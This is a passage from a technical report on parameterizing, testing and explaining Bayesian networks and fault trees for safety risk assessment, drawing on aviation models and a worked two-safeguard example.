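Real tables often do not follow the formula. Rohmer cites a study of three existing networks in which noisy-MAX, the version for variables with more than two states, fitted up to half of the tables in two of them. Rohmer also notes a problem with reasoning from effects back to causes. Under noisy-OR, once the effect is known to be absent, learning about one cause does not change the probabilities of the others. But an investigator who knows that a safeguard held, and then learns that the attacker used an unfamiliar technique, might infer that the attacker probably had no help from an insider.

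### Ranked nodes and interpolation

*Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks*, by Fenton, Neil and Galan Caballero, proposes a formula for variables with ordered grades. Each grade occupies an equal part of a scale from 0 to 1, so with five grades "low" runs from 0.2 to 0.4. The formula takes a weighted average of the parents' positions on this scale and spreads the child's probability around it with a normal curve, cut off at 0 and 1.

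Suppose a maintenance crew's attention to safety depends on its competence, with a weight of 3, and on management's attention to safety, with a weight of 1. The crew's competence is very high (0.9) and management's attention is low (0.3). Using the midpoint of each grade for simplicity, the average is

(3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.75.

With a standard deviation of 0.1, the crew's attention has a 63% probability of being high, 30% of being very high and 7% of being average. The same two weights and standard deviation determine all 25 rows of the table.

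A reviewer can check those three numbers quickly, but the choice of average matters as much. A weighted mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. The method also offers a minimum, a maximum and a mixture of the two. Under the minimum, management's low attention would count for more in this row. According to Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, experts have to find the weights and the spread by trial and error. The settings they rejected would inform a reviewer, but they are lost unless somebody saves them.

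Interpolation starts from complete rows instead. In an example from Podofillini and colleagues (2015), the probability of human error depends on four grades of interface quality and three levels of task complexity, which gives a table of 12 rows. The analysts begin with the four rows that combine the best or worst interface with the simplest or most complex task, which they call anchors. They summarise each anchor by an average position on a scale from 1 (very low probability of error) to 5 (very high). For the simplest task, the best interface has a position of 1.2 and the worst 4.8, so the two grades between them get evenly spaced positions of 2.4 and 3.6.

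Each step on that scale is a factor of ten, so the row halfway between one error in 10,000 and near-certain error is one error in 100, not one in two. Someone who reads only the anchors could easily miss this. Podofillini and colleagues acknowledge that the other rows are hard to validate, writing that "anything goes within the anchors".

The number of anchors doubles with each parent. If all the parents are yes/no variables, every row is an anchor, so the method saves no work. A newer method, InterBeta, needs only the best row, the worst row and, in one version, a weight for each parent.

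### The same table filled twice

Suppose an expert thinks a safeguard usually holds against an unfamiliar technique or an attacker with inside help, but rarely against both together. One analyst asks the expert about the first three rows of the table (neither cause, then each alone) and uses noisy-OR to fill in the last row (both causes). Another asks about only the first and last rows and interpolates the middle two, giving the causes equal weight. The numbers in this example are invented.

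| Unfamiliar technique | Inside help | Expert's view | Noisy-OR | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.475 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Each method matches the expert's probabilities in the rows the analyst asked about but is badly wrong in the others. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale would give 0.21 instead of 0.475, so the interpolated values also depend on which scale the analyst chooses.

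Comparing the overall failure rate with experience would expose interpolation's error but not noisy-OR's. If 10% of attackers use an unfamiliar technique and, independently, 1% have inside help, the safeguard fails 5.6% of the time according to the expert, 9.7% according to interpolation and 5.5% according to noisy-OR. The row that noisy-OR gets wrong is rare in the past record, but a determined attacker would try to bring it about.

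This supports the objection that a compact formula hides an assumption. The 15% failure rate for the safeguard against both causes together follows from assuming that the causes never reinforce each other, not from anyone's direct judgment of that rate. The assumption appears in neither the diagram nor the list of inputs.

A reviewer can test the assumption row by row. Once the formula has filled the table, the reviewer can pick a row that the analyst did not ask about, ask an expert for the probability, and only then reveal the calculated value. In the example, one question about the last row would expose the problem with noisy-OR. Missing arrows are harder to test because there is no number to compare with the expert's answer.

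I would not call this a complete answer to the objection.

A five-parent noisy-OR table has 26 rows that the analyst did not ask about, and testing them all would take more work than the formula saved. The ten rows with exactly two causes are a sensible place to start because they show which pairs reinforce each other. If a row fails the test, the analyst can replace its value and record why. A row can be wrong even if an expert agrees with it.

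Blomaard and colleagues used formulas to try to reproduce tables that experts had filled in completely. The largest table, from a model of polar bear survival, has 72 rows and four possible outcomes. InterBeta with parent weights needed 11 numbers and gave the same most likely outcome as the experts in 55 rows. Ranked nodes matched the experts in 41. The test favoured the formulas, because a computer had chosen their inputs to fit the finished table as closely as possible.

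### Which formulas can represent strong interactions

Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, compared five methods on two simple examples from human reliability analysis. One added time pressure to the interface and task complexity, which makes a table of 36 rows. The researchers wanted the methods to represent two rules:

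- if the interface is bad enough to force errors, the probability of error is always high;
- if the task is very complex and time pressure is very high, the probability of error is always high.

The second rule is an interaction because it depends on two factors together. Three methods had trouble with interactions: the Elicitation BBN, the Cain calculator, and the formula that Røed and colleagues proposed for offshore work. According to Rohmer's summary, this is because they collect information about one factor at a time. Ranked nodes was not one of the three, but Podofillini and colleagues had earlier called its response to strong interactions "stiff". Ranked nodes and the offshore formula also had difficulty making some rows more uncertain than others.

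Functional interpolation performed best, but the number of anchors it needs grows exponentially. The three researchers had developed that method, and they chose the tests to suit human reliability. They tested what the formulas can represent, but did not test whether one method helps experts give better answers or helps reviewers find more mistakes. The finding about interactions is still useful to reviewers, who can ask, for any formula, whether the analyst ever asked a question about two factors at once.

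### The expert judgements behind the Dutch aviation model

CATS, the Dutch air transport model, used correlations to avoid large tables. *Aviation Risks with continuous/discrete non parametric BBNs* (Krugła, 2008) describes how the team obtained them by asking experts how likely one variable was to be above its median if another was above its own. An answer of 0.5 means no relationship, and 0.7 converts to a correlation of 0.57. The conversion assumes a particular joint distribution, the normal copula.

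The same probability can convert to different correlations, depending on the question the expert was asked. A maintenance engineer estimated a 0.7 probability that technicians above grade 4 on a seven-point sleepiness scale make more errors than the median. This converted to a correlation of only 0.23, because the question concerned an unusually tired group. A reviewer cannot check the conversion from the two numbers without also seeing the question.

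The evidence behind the three models of human error was uneven. Five experts answered 23 questions for the flight crew model. Six took part for the air traffic control model, but the team dropped one whose answers were inconsistent with each other. The maintenance model relied on one engineer, partly because the team had about a month left. The Netherlands Ministry of Transport report calls five experts "barely enough" and one "obviously insufficient".

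Some differences between sources are visible only in the notes. One correlation in the flight crew model came later from a single risk analyst who was not a pilot, but "expert judgement" would describe it as well as the others. Notes can also explain surprising numbers. The air traffic control model predicts fewer errors in heavier traffic because, as the experts explained, busy controllers are more alert. Without that note, the relationship looks like a sign error.

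A reviewer can test correlations in much the same way as table rows, by turning each one into a concrete case. In the maintenance model, limiting a technician's experience to three years raises the average error figure from 0.50 to 0.52. A maintenance manager can judge whether that increase seems too small.

### Protocols that leave a record

Elicitation protocols are set procedures for questioning experts and combining their answers. Three of them preserve different things.

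| Protocol | How several answers become one | What the record can preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Cooke's Classical Model | Experts who do better on test questions get more weight | The questions, each expert's ranges, the scores and the weights |
| IDEA | Experts answer alone, discuss, and answer again; the analyst averages the second answers, with or without weights | Both rounds of answers, which show who changed their mind |
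| SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework | Experts judge alone, then agree on what an impartial observer would conclude from their discussion | The evidence, the first judgements and the group's reasons |

Roger Cooke, who devised the first protocol, also co-wrote CATS. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for quantities whose true values the analyst knows and the expert does not. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these percentages by at least as much as the expert being scored. The weights also reward narrow ranges, so an expert cannot gain by making every range very wide.

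The best-calibrated expert on flight crews scored 0.66. The maintenance engineer scored 0.00009, which is very poor, but weighting could not correct for this because there was no other maintenance expert to give weight to. A reviewer can at least see the problem from the published score. Even a good score would be indirect evidence here, since answers to test questions about quantities do not show how well someone judges the relationships between them.

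Blomaard and colleagues used two ecological networks, one with a fuller record of the experts' answers than the other. For the first, ten experts on pollinating insects followed the IDEA protocol. Their individual answers were kept, so Blomaard and colleagues could rebuild the table for each expert separately. For the second, a polar bear network, eight experts circulated a spreadsheet until they reached a consensus. Only the final numbers remain, and a reviewer cannot tell from them whether the experts ever disagreed.

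A structured procedure can also hide dissent. The CATS team asked seven pilots to compare ways airline management can reduce fatigue and other problems. It removed pilots whose comparisons were inconsistent and reported only the group's results. Most of the pilots had said that the definitions of "weather" and "workload" might not reflect reality, and the team asked them to carry on and do their best. That objection concerns the model itself, so it would not appear in any set of weights.

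Language models could answer questions about every row in minutes, which would remove the main reason for using a formula. But these protocols would give a reviewer less assurance about a model's answers than about an expert's. Test questions work only if the expert does not know the true values, and published values may be in a model's training data. Repeated runs of one model also lack the independence of separate experts, so close agreement between them is little evidence that the answers are right. The analyst would need to record the model version, the exact prompt and all the answers, including any discarded.

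### A provenance record for one row

The following record is for the last row of the safeguard table, after a test showed that the noisy-OR value was too low. The entries are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Row | Safeguard fails; unfamiliar technique: yes; inside help: yes |
| Definitions | "Inside help" means that an employee with access to the safeguard cooperates |
| Value in use | 0.90 |
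| Method | Direct judgement, replacing a noisy-OR value of 0.15 |
| Question | The exact words, including what experts should assume about other causes |
| Experts | Four, identified by code, with their fields and any financial interest in the result |
| Individual answers | 0.95, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.80, each with a range, from before and after discussion |
| Combination | Equal weights; calibration scores attached |
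| Evidence | The test reports and incident records that the experts saw |
| Reasons and dissent | The expert who answered 0.80 thinks access logs would expose many insiders |
| History | Dates, the person who made each change, and the earlier values |

If a formula filled a row, the record should include the formula's name and version, links to the inputs, and any tests of that row. Codes allow experts to remain anonymous, but confidential evidence, such as the safety cases behind the 1997 network, is harder to handle. The record can at least give the number of cases and list who is allowed to inspect them.

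## Reporting sensitivity and the value of further information

A provenance record helps a reviewer check one number, but a large model has far more numbers than anyone can trace. Sensitivity analysis measures how much the result changes when an input or assumption changes, which helps the reviewer decide what to check first. Fault trees have a few standard measures for this, while Bayesian networks have a wider range of methods, which reviewers have had less practice using.

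### Importance measures for fault trees

The four common measures compare the probability of the top event, P, with what it would be if one basic event were certain (P₁) or impossible (P₀).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | P₁ − P₀ | The difference the event makes to the result |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | (P − P₀) / P | The share of the risk that would disappear if the event could not happen |
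| Risk achievement worth | P₁ / P | How many times higher the risk would be if the event were certain |
| Risk reduction worth | P / P₀ | How many times lower the risk would be if the event could not happen |

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), written for the NRC, explains that risk reduction worth helps an engineer choose improvements, while risk achievement worth identifies the parts whose reliability most needs protecting.

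The second fault tree for the two safeguards, which includes the unseen technique C, shows how the measures can disagree.

| Basic event | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Risk achievement worth | Risk reduction worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C occurs | 0.300 | 0.92 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| The technique works against the first safeguard | 0.052 | 0.85 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
| Ordinary fault in the first safeguard | 0.071 | 0.11 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

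C ranks first on every measure, but the order of the other two events depends on the measure. Making the first safeguard immune to the technique would remove 85% of the risk. Eliminating ordinary faults in that safeguard would remove only 11%, but if such a fault were permanent, the risk would triple.

Reviewers find these measures easy to read partly because each has the same plain meaning in every tree. Reviewers also have rules for using them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) describes one set of thresholds. A component counts as highly significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth is above 2, or if its Fussell-Vesely importance alone is above 0.1 or its risk achievement worth alone is above 100. In a draft guideline, NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade body,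 told plant owners to expect a normal NRC review if they used its method for sorting components by safety significance, and a "more involved" one if they used another. An analyst using a Bayesian network would not have that advantage, even if the results were clear.

The committee called the choice of thresholds for the measures somewhat arbitrary and said that nobody knew how the thresholds related to the frequency of core damage. It also noted that a group of components can matter even if no single member does. For example, 100 valves that each contribute 0.1% of the risk would all fall below the 0.005 (0.5%) threshold, but together they contribute 10%.

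Importance measures also cover only the events in the tree. In the simple tree without C, each safeguard has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, because the harm cannot occur unless both fail. That result gives a reviewer no reason to suspect a common cause.

### Changing one number in a network

An analyst can calculate the same measures for a network, but the result can depend on why a safeguard is unavailable. If the first safeguard is observed to have failed, the probability of harm rises to 0.325, because the failure is evidence that C is present. Switching the safeguard off for maintenance provides no evidence of C, and the probability of harm is then 0.1. The risk achievement worth is 10 in the first case and 3.1 in the second, so the reviewer needs to know which one the analyst calculated.

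A one-parameter sensitivity function gives the result for every possible value of a single table entry. Kjærulff and van der Gaag (2013), in *Making Sensitivity Analysis Computationally Efficient*, give its general form, where x is the entry, y is the result, and the other letters are constants that depend on the rest of the network:

y = (αx + β) / (γx + δ).

Without any observations, the denominator equals 1 and the function is a straight line. If x is the first safeguard's probability of failure when C is present, the probability of harm is 0.055x + 0.00225. Raising x from 0.55 to 0.70 raises the result from 0.0325 to 0.04075.

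With observations, the line becomes a curve. Suppose the harm has occurred and an investigator wants the probability that C was present. This is

0.055x / (0.055x + 0.00225),

which is 93% when x is 0.55 and 94% when x is 0.70, but only 55% when x is 0.05. Analysts often report just the slope at the current value. Anyone who extended the slope at 0.55 down to 0.05 would get 87% instead of 55%. The full functions are cheap to produce. With the method that Kjærulff and van der Gaag describe, software obtains them for every entry in the network from three passes through it, where trying out values one by one would take thousands of calculations.

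A reviewer should also check whether the analyst reports absolute or relative changes. *When do Numbers Really Matter?* (2011) proves that small changes in the inputs cause only a small absolute change in a result close to 0 or 1. This guarantee is of little use in safety work, where a small absolute change can be a large relative one. If the probability of an accident rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, the absolute change is only 0.000009, but the accident becomes ten times as likely.

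### Changing several numbers together

If unseen techniques are more effective than the analyst thought, the 0.55 is probably too low for both safeguards. Raising both entries to 0.70 gives

0.1 × 0.70² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.05125.

The two separate increases of 0.00825 would take the result only to 0.049. The remaining 0.00225 comes from the two changes acting together.

The gap is small here but can be much larger. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2024) gives an example with two medical tests and a disease. Changing the probability of a positive result on either test alone barely affects the probability of disease, but raising both together increases it steeply.

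Testing every combination is impractical, because a function of n entries can have 2ⁿ constants in its numerator and as many in its denominator. Bolt and Renooij (2014), in *Local Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Multiple Simultaneous Parameter Shifts*, note that analysts often vary only one or two entries for this reason. Analysts can instead start from a result that would matter and search for the changes that would produce it. *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks* (2012) gives an efficient method for doing this with several entries in one table. However, the two entries of 0.55 are in different tables, so this search would not find their joint effect.

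With variance-based indices, an analyst can vary all the uncertain numbers at once. The analyst gives each number a range and calculates how much of the variance in the result comes from each. For a result f and an uncertain number θ, the variance component is

S = Var(E[f | θ]) / Var(f),

where E[f | θ] is the average result for a given value of θ. A second figure, the total index, also includes the number's interactions with others. Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli calculated both for 55 entries in a network built from a survey about the Covid-19 pandemic. The ranking by total index had a correlation of only 0.46 with the ranking from changing one entry at a time. (The paper's text and table disagree about which entry has the most influence, which a reviewer with the model file could settle by running the analysis again.)

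Their method assumes that errors in different numbers are independent. Suppose each 0.55 could lie anywhere between 0.40 and 0.70. If both depend on the same unknown, such as how good the new techniques are, they will be too high or too low together, and the standard deviation of the result will be about 40% larger than if they varied independently. An analyst who treats the errors as independent repeats the simple fault tree's mistake in the uncertainty analysis.

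Variance-based indices can also hide the effect of rare conditions. Krugła calculated a similar index for CATS, the Dutch aviation network. The index for aircraft generation was only 0.015, so this variable explained 1.5% of the variance in accident probability. But restricting the model to the oldest generation raised the average accident probability from 3.2 to 51 in a million, about 16 times as high. (The thesis prints the ratio as 6.2, which does not match its averages.) The index is low partly because those aircraft make up 0.08% of the fleet. Weighting conditions by how common they are is reasonable for an airline industry, but not when an attacker can seek out the rare condition. The index was also unstable, since a run with half as many samples gave 0.0365.

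### Ranking variables and testing arrows

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the two-safeguard network, learning whether C is present removes about 46% of the uncertainty about the harm, and learning whether the first safeguard has failed removes about 56%. Mutual information is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it does not identify the best place to intervene or show whether the probabilities are right.

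Leonelli, Smith and Wright (2024), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, propose measuring a whole probability table by its diameter, the largest difference between any two rows, on a scale from 0 (the parents have no effect) to 1. Each safeguard's table has a diameter of 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.5. An analyst can use the diameter before all the tables are complete to decide where careful elicitation is worthwhile. But it suits decisions in which improbable events matter little. A safeguard that normally fails once in 1,000 attempts, and once in 20 when C is present, has a diameter of only 0.049, although C makes failure 50 times as likely.

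To test an arrow, the analyst removes it and recalculates. Renooij, in *Bayesian Network Sensitivity to Arc-Removal*, does this by making the rows of the child's probability table equal, so that the parent has no effect. If the arrow from C to the first safeguard is removed, and the safeguard fails 10% of the time in every case, the probability of harm falls from 0.0325 to 0.01, so the arrow matters. Renooij wanted to simplify networks, arguing that experts tend to draw too many arrows, whereas Tennant and colleagues advised epidemiologists to include arrows by default.

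Missing arrows are harder to test because a new arrow needs new numbers, but an analyst can still calculate limits on the probability of harm. Suppose there may be an unknown link between the two safeguards, but each still fails 55% of the time with C and 5% without it. The probability of harm is highest, at 0.1, in the earlier case where the second safeguard always fails when the first does. It is lowest, at 0.01, if they fail together as rarely as possible. In that case, they never fail together without C, but do so 10% of the time with C because their failure rates add up to 110%. This range shows a reviewer how much depends on the missing arrow, without anyone having to estimate its strength.

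Analysts seldom compare several alternative diagrams. *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026) acknowledges that a complete test of structure would require this, but instead uses calculations that set a variable by intervention, which removes the arrows into it. Seven of eleven structural assumptions passed. Such tests can cast doubt on an existing arrow, but they cannot reveal a missing arrow or variable.

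### The sensitivity studies of the FAA model

The FAA's aviation model, ISAM, consists of event sequence diagrams and fault trees, so the standard importance measures should suit it. Noh and Shortle applied three of these measures in *Sensitivity Analysis of Event Sequence Diagrams for Aircraft Accident Scenarios* to find which of ISAM's several thousand numbers most needed better data.

Fussell-Vesely importance could not distinguish between most of the events in the diagram for a system failure during take-off. Eight of the 11 branching events had a probability of zero, because the accidents they lead to were not in the records. Making an event impossible changes nothing if its probability is already zero, so all eight had zero importance. Noh and Shortle dropped the measure for most of the study. Birnbaum importance and risk achievement worth gave very similar rankings, but this is weak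 confirmation, because P₀ equals P for events with a probability of zero and the two measures must rank those events in the same order.

Trying every combination of 0 and 1 for the 11 branching events, which took 2,048 calculations, again put two events joint first: the aircraft failing to lift off and the crew losing control after lift-off. Shortle (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Integrated Safety Assessment Model (ISAM)*, then replaced 0 and 1 with narrower ranges. Both events dropped to joint fifth, and running out of runway after a low-speed rejected take-off came first, so the ranking depended heavily on the ranges the analyst chose.

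The choice of outcome also mattered. To compare events across all 35 diagrams, Noh and Shortle raised the probability of every event with the same label by 1%.

| Event | Change in accidents | Change in fatalities |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control does not resolve the conflict | +0.622% | +0.163% |
| Flight crew does not maintain control | +0.187% | +0.498% |
| Flight crew does not abandon an unsafe approach | −0.069% | −0.525% |

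Air traffic control ranked first for accidents because more than half of them were conflicts on taxiways or aprons, which hardly ever kill anyone. In a later dataset, only 190 of 579 accidents were such conflicts, so the order might change again. The negative figures mean that, in the model, fewer people die if crews abandon fewer unsafe approaches. A reviewer should ask whether abandoned approaches are in fact dangerous or the branch probabilities are wrong, since the analysts inferred most of those probabilities from other numbers.

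*Uncertainty Analysis for Event Sequence Diagrams in Aviation Safety* (Zare Noghabi and Shortle, 2016) examines the uncertainty that remains when a type of accident is absent from the data, which covered about 208.6 million US flights from 1995 to 2013. If a type of accident never happened in that period, the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is 3.689 accidents, or about one in every 57 million flights.

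A large number of accidents did not necessarily make every branch probability more certain. For aircraft that meet severe weather, the data contained 202 accidents with injuries, one break-up in flight and no collisions with the ground. Zare Noghabi and Shortle divided the standard deviation of each branch probability by its mean, and got 0.07 for injuries, 0.95 for break-up and 3.16 for loss of control. The last figure comes entirely from the starting distribution, since a shape parameter of 0.1 with no observations gives 1/√0.1 (the other two match 1/√202.1 and 1/√1.1). They acknowledge that results for unobserved accidents are sensitive to the starting distribution. This problem will be common in models of AI catastrophes that have never happened.

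None of these studies could detect a missing variable, and Shortle's first caveat is that the analysis treats the model as the truth. Noh and Shortle (2015), in *Fast-Time Simulation for Event Sequence Diagrams in Aviation Safety*, simulated the physics of an aircraft whose systems fail during take-off. The simulation included the moment of failure, the crew's decision time, the aircraft type and the runway length. They found that accident probabilities were sensitive to several parameters that the event trees do not directly include. Overruns had a probability of zero in ISAM because none had happened in these circumstances, but they were possible in the simulation, and the discrepancy was larger for big aircraft and short runways.

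The moment of failure is an example of a hidden common cause. When the failure comes late, the crew is more likely to reject the take-off at high speed and to have too little runway left. The tree did not include the moment of failure, so no importance measure could have ranked it.

### When more information is worth buying

A model input can have a large effect on the estimated risk without changing what anyone should do. The value of information is how much learning something would improve a decision, on average.

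Suppose the harm in the two-safeguard example costs 1,000, and the developer can buy an extra safeguard for 20 that halves the probability of harm. Without it, the expected loss is 0.0325 × 1,000 = 32.5. With it, the expected loss is 20 + 16.25 = 36.25, so the developer should not buy it. The safeguard is worth buying only if the probability of harm is above 0.04.

Now suppose the developer can learn in advance whether C is present.

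| C | Expected loss without the extra safeguard | Expected loss with it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 302.5 | 171.25 | Buy |
| Absent | 2.5 | 21.25 | Do not buy |

C is present 10% of the time, so the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 171.25 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 19.375. Perfect information about C is therefore worth 32.5 − 19.375 = 13.125, which is the most the developer should pay for any test of whether C is present.

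An imperfect test is worth less than a perfect one. If it detects C 80% of the time and gives a false alarm in 10% of other cases, the developer should buy the safeguard after an alarm. The expected loss is then 23.69, so the test is worth about 8.8. It would not be worth buying at a price of 10, although a perfect test would be. A test that detects C half the time, with false alarms in 40% of other cases, is worth nothing because an alarm would not change the decision. The alarm raises the probability of C from 10% to 12%, which leaves the probability of harm just below 0.04.

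Information about a number in the model can be worth much less than information about C. Suppose reviewers disagree over whether the failure probability under C is 0.55 or 0.70 for both safeguards, and the two values are equally likely. The average probability of harm is then about 0.042, so the developer should buy the extra safeguard, with an expected loss of 40.94. A study that settled the disagreement first would reduce the expected loss to 39.06, so it would be worth 1.875. Detecting C is worth far more, even though raising the failure probability from 0.55 to 0.70 increases the risk of harm by more than half.

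These values depend on the model and on the cost assigned to the harm. If the harm cost more than about 1,231 instead of 1,000, the developer should buy the safeguard even without a test. If the model left out C, nobody could use it to calculate the value of looking for C.

### A minimum sensitivity report

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the experts who classify a plant's components to receive sensitivity analyses, results from alternative methods, and an evaluation of how these affected the overall risk, in addition to a list of importance measures. It also wanted them to know the limits of the chosen method. A similar report on a Bayesian network could be short.

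| What to report | Entry for the two safeguards |
|---|---|
| The result, and the value at which the decision changes | 0.0325; buy the extra safeguard above 0.04 |
| The effect of each influential number over a justified range | One safeguard's 0.55 raised to 0.70: 0.04075 |
| The effect of changing related numbers together | Both raised to 0.70: 0.05125 |
| The smallest changes that would alter the decision | Both raised to 0.614, or the probability of C raised to 12.5% |
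| The effect of removing important arrows | No arrow from C to the first safeguard: 0.01 |
| Limits for doubtful missing arrows | Unknown link between the safeguards: 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Numbers for events that nobody has observed | The upper limit and the starting distribution, if any |
| The value of the best available test | 8.8, compared with 13.125 for perfect information |
| Known influences that the model leaves out | For example, an attacker's ability to retry |

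The fourth row may be the most useful to a reviewer, because it is easier to judge whether C's probability could plausibly be 12.5% than whether it is exactly 10%.

The analyst should set the ranges before seeing the results and record the reasons for them, since Shortle's rankings changed with the ranges. The reviewer should also choose some of the joint changes and missing arrows to test. This requires the model file, but not expensive software. *Sensitivity and robustness analysis in Bayesian networks with the bnmonitor R package* (2021) describes a free program that calculates sensitivity functions for networks built from data or expert judgement.

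## Explaining a network's conclusions to human reviewers

A sensitivity report helps a reviewer find the numbers that matter most, but the reviewer may also want to know how an observation leads to a conclusion. A fault tree's minimal cut sets provide a ready form of explanation, whereas for a Bayesian network someone has to choose what to explain and how.

Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), divide the methods into three groups:

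- explaining the evidence means finding the unobserved events that best account for what was observed, as in a medical diagnosis;
- explaining the model means presenting its variables, arrows and probabilities in a readable form;
- explaining the reasoning means showing how the observations changed a probability, why an expected result did not appear, or what other observations would have led to.

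They consider explanation harder for Bayesian networks than for older expert systems, which imitated the way human experts reason.

### Two failures and their likely cause

Suppose both safeguards in the earlier example have failed, and an investigator wants to know whether the attacker used the unseen technique, C. Before the failures, C had a probability of 0.1, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each safeguard fails 55% of the time with C and 5% of the time without it, so each failure multiplies the odds by 0.55/0.05 = 11:

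1/9 × 11 × 11 = 121/9, or about 13.4 to 1.

C now has a probability of 0.93. The logarithm of each factor is called the weight of evidence. In base 10, the log odds start at −0.95 and each failure adds 1.04, for a total of 1.13. Software can draw these weights as bars on a balance sheet, with evidence for C on one side and evidence against it on the other.

A reviewer can check this explanation by hand. However, multiplying by 11 twice is correct only because the network has no arrow between the safeguards. If the second safeguard always fails when the first does, its failure adds no evidence, and the probability of C stays at 0.55. Lacave and Díez point out that the importance of each finding in one such balance sheet depends on the order in which the user enters the evidence. If two safeguards always fail together, the failure entered first gets the factor of 11, and the other gets a factor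 of 1.

The corresponding minimal cut set is "C occurs, and the technique works against both safeguards". To check it, a reviewer only has to ask whether those events would cause the harm, which does not depend on any probability. But the cut set is easier to check partly because it claims less, since it describes one way the harm can happen but not how likely it is that the harm happened that way.

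An analyst can also use the tree to answer the investigator's question. The probabilities of the three cut sets that include C add up to 0.0329, which is 93% of the 0.0354 total for all four. Adding them is a good approximation here because the cut sets seldom occur together. But this explanation depends on the same probabilities and independence assumptions as the network's.

### The main techniques

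| Technique | What the user supplies | What comes back for the two safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable explanation | The observations | C was present (0.93) |
| Weight of evidence | The observations and a hypothesis | A factor of 11 for each failure |
| Path tracing | An observation and a variable of interest | The first failure makes C more likely, which makes a second failure more likely |
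| Scenarios | The observations and a hypothesis | "A new technique beat both safeguards" (0.03025) against "two ordinary failures coincided" (0.00225) |
| Argument generation | A claim and a model of the reader's beliefs | A case for the claim, with replies to objections |
| Language model | The model file, the calculated results and a question | Free text |

The most probable explanation is the single most likely combination of values for the unobserved variables, and it can be misleading. Suppose only one safeguard has failed, so the probability that the attacker used a new technique (C) is 0.55. If the modeller had divided C into ten equally likely techniques, each would have a probability of 0.055, compared with 0.45 for "no new technique". The most probable explanation would then be that the attacker used no new technique, even though the probability that they used one is still 0.55.

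Path tracing identifies the chains of arrows that carry the effect of an observation. BANTER, a tool for medical decisions and training, reports the shortest and strongest paths. It defines the strength of a path as the smallest change in probability at any variable along it. After the first safeguard fails, the probability of C rises by 0.45 and that of a second failure by 0.225, so the path's strength is 0.225. Because this measure uses absolute changes, the software might leave out a path that makes a rare accident far more likely. INSITE, the method that BANTER built on, also shades the paths that conflict with the overall conclusion, which helps reviewers find contrary evidence. However, its computation grows exponentially with the size of the network.

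Scenarios draw on psychological research showing that people judge explanations by weighing the most credible stories. The network itself does not calculate its results from stories. The two scenarios in the table cover every possibility, but a few scenarios from a large network may cover only a small part of the total probability, so a reviewer should ask how much they cover.

The Nice Argument Generator, a research system from the 1990s, uses one network to model the subject and another to model the user's beliefs, then searches for an argument that will convince that user. This may suit teaching, but it works poorly for an audit, because two reviewers with different beliefs could receive different arguments for the same probability.

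Verbal explanations also have to put probabilities into words. One method that Lacave and Díez describe uses "a great deal more likely" when a probability rises at least fivefold. In a later experiment, people's choice of words depended more on the difference between two probabilities than on their ratio. For a rare accident, the ratio can be large even when the difference is tiny, so the explanation needs to include the numbers as well.

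### Explaining the model before using it

Describing a network in sentences can expose some of the assumptions that critics say are hidden in it. Marek Druzdzel proposed templates for doing this. For a noisy-OR table, a template states that one cause does not alter the tendency of another to produce the effect. For the safeguard in the earlier example, the sentence would be "An unfamiliar technique does not affect the tendency of inside help to cause a failure, and vice versa." An expert who thinks the safeguard rarely holds against both together would object at once. A reviewer could read one such sentence for each table that uses a formula, though nobody would read one for every missing arrow in a large network.

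Elvira, a program developed by several Spanish universities, colours each arrow according to whether higher values of the parent always make higher values of the child more likely, always make them less likely, or neither. The link between heavy traffic and fewer controller errors in the Dutch aviation model would stand out in such a diagram. But the colours do not show how causes combine. The safeguard's two arrows get the same colour under noisy-OR as under the expert's own probabilities, even though the two sets of probabilities differ sixfold when both causes are present.

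### Explaining away

If somebody is sneezing, learning that they have an allergy makes a cold less likely, because the allergy already accounts for the sneezing. This is called explaining away, and it is easy to get wrong because the diagram has no arrow between the two causes.

Lacave and Díez's review includes an incorrect sample sentence: "Given sneezing, cold and allergy are independent." In the review's example, 8% of people have a cold, a cold and an allergy each cause sneezing 90% of the time, and other causes do so 10% of the time. If we assume that 10% of people have an allergy, sneezing raises the probability of a cold from 8% to 31%, and learning that the person has an allergy lowers it to 9%, so the two are not independent given sneezing.

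A reader who knows about explaining away can still be wrong about which way a probability will move. Suppose again that 10% of attackers use an unfamiliar technique and, independently, 1% have inside help. The safeguard fails, and an investigator then learns that the attacker had inside help. The results below use the noisy-OR table and the expert's table from the earlier comparison.

| Probability of an unfamiliar technique | Noisy-OR | Expert's table |
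|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 10% | 10% |
| After the failure | 18% | 19% |
| After also learning of inside help | 14% | 50% |

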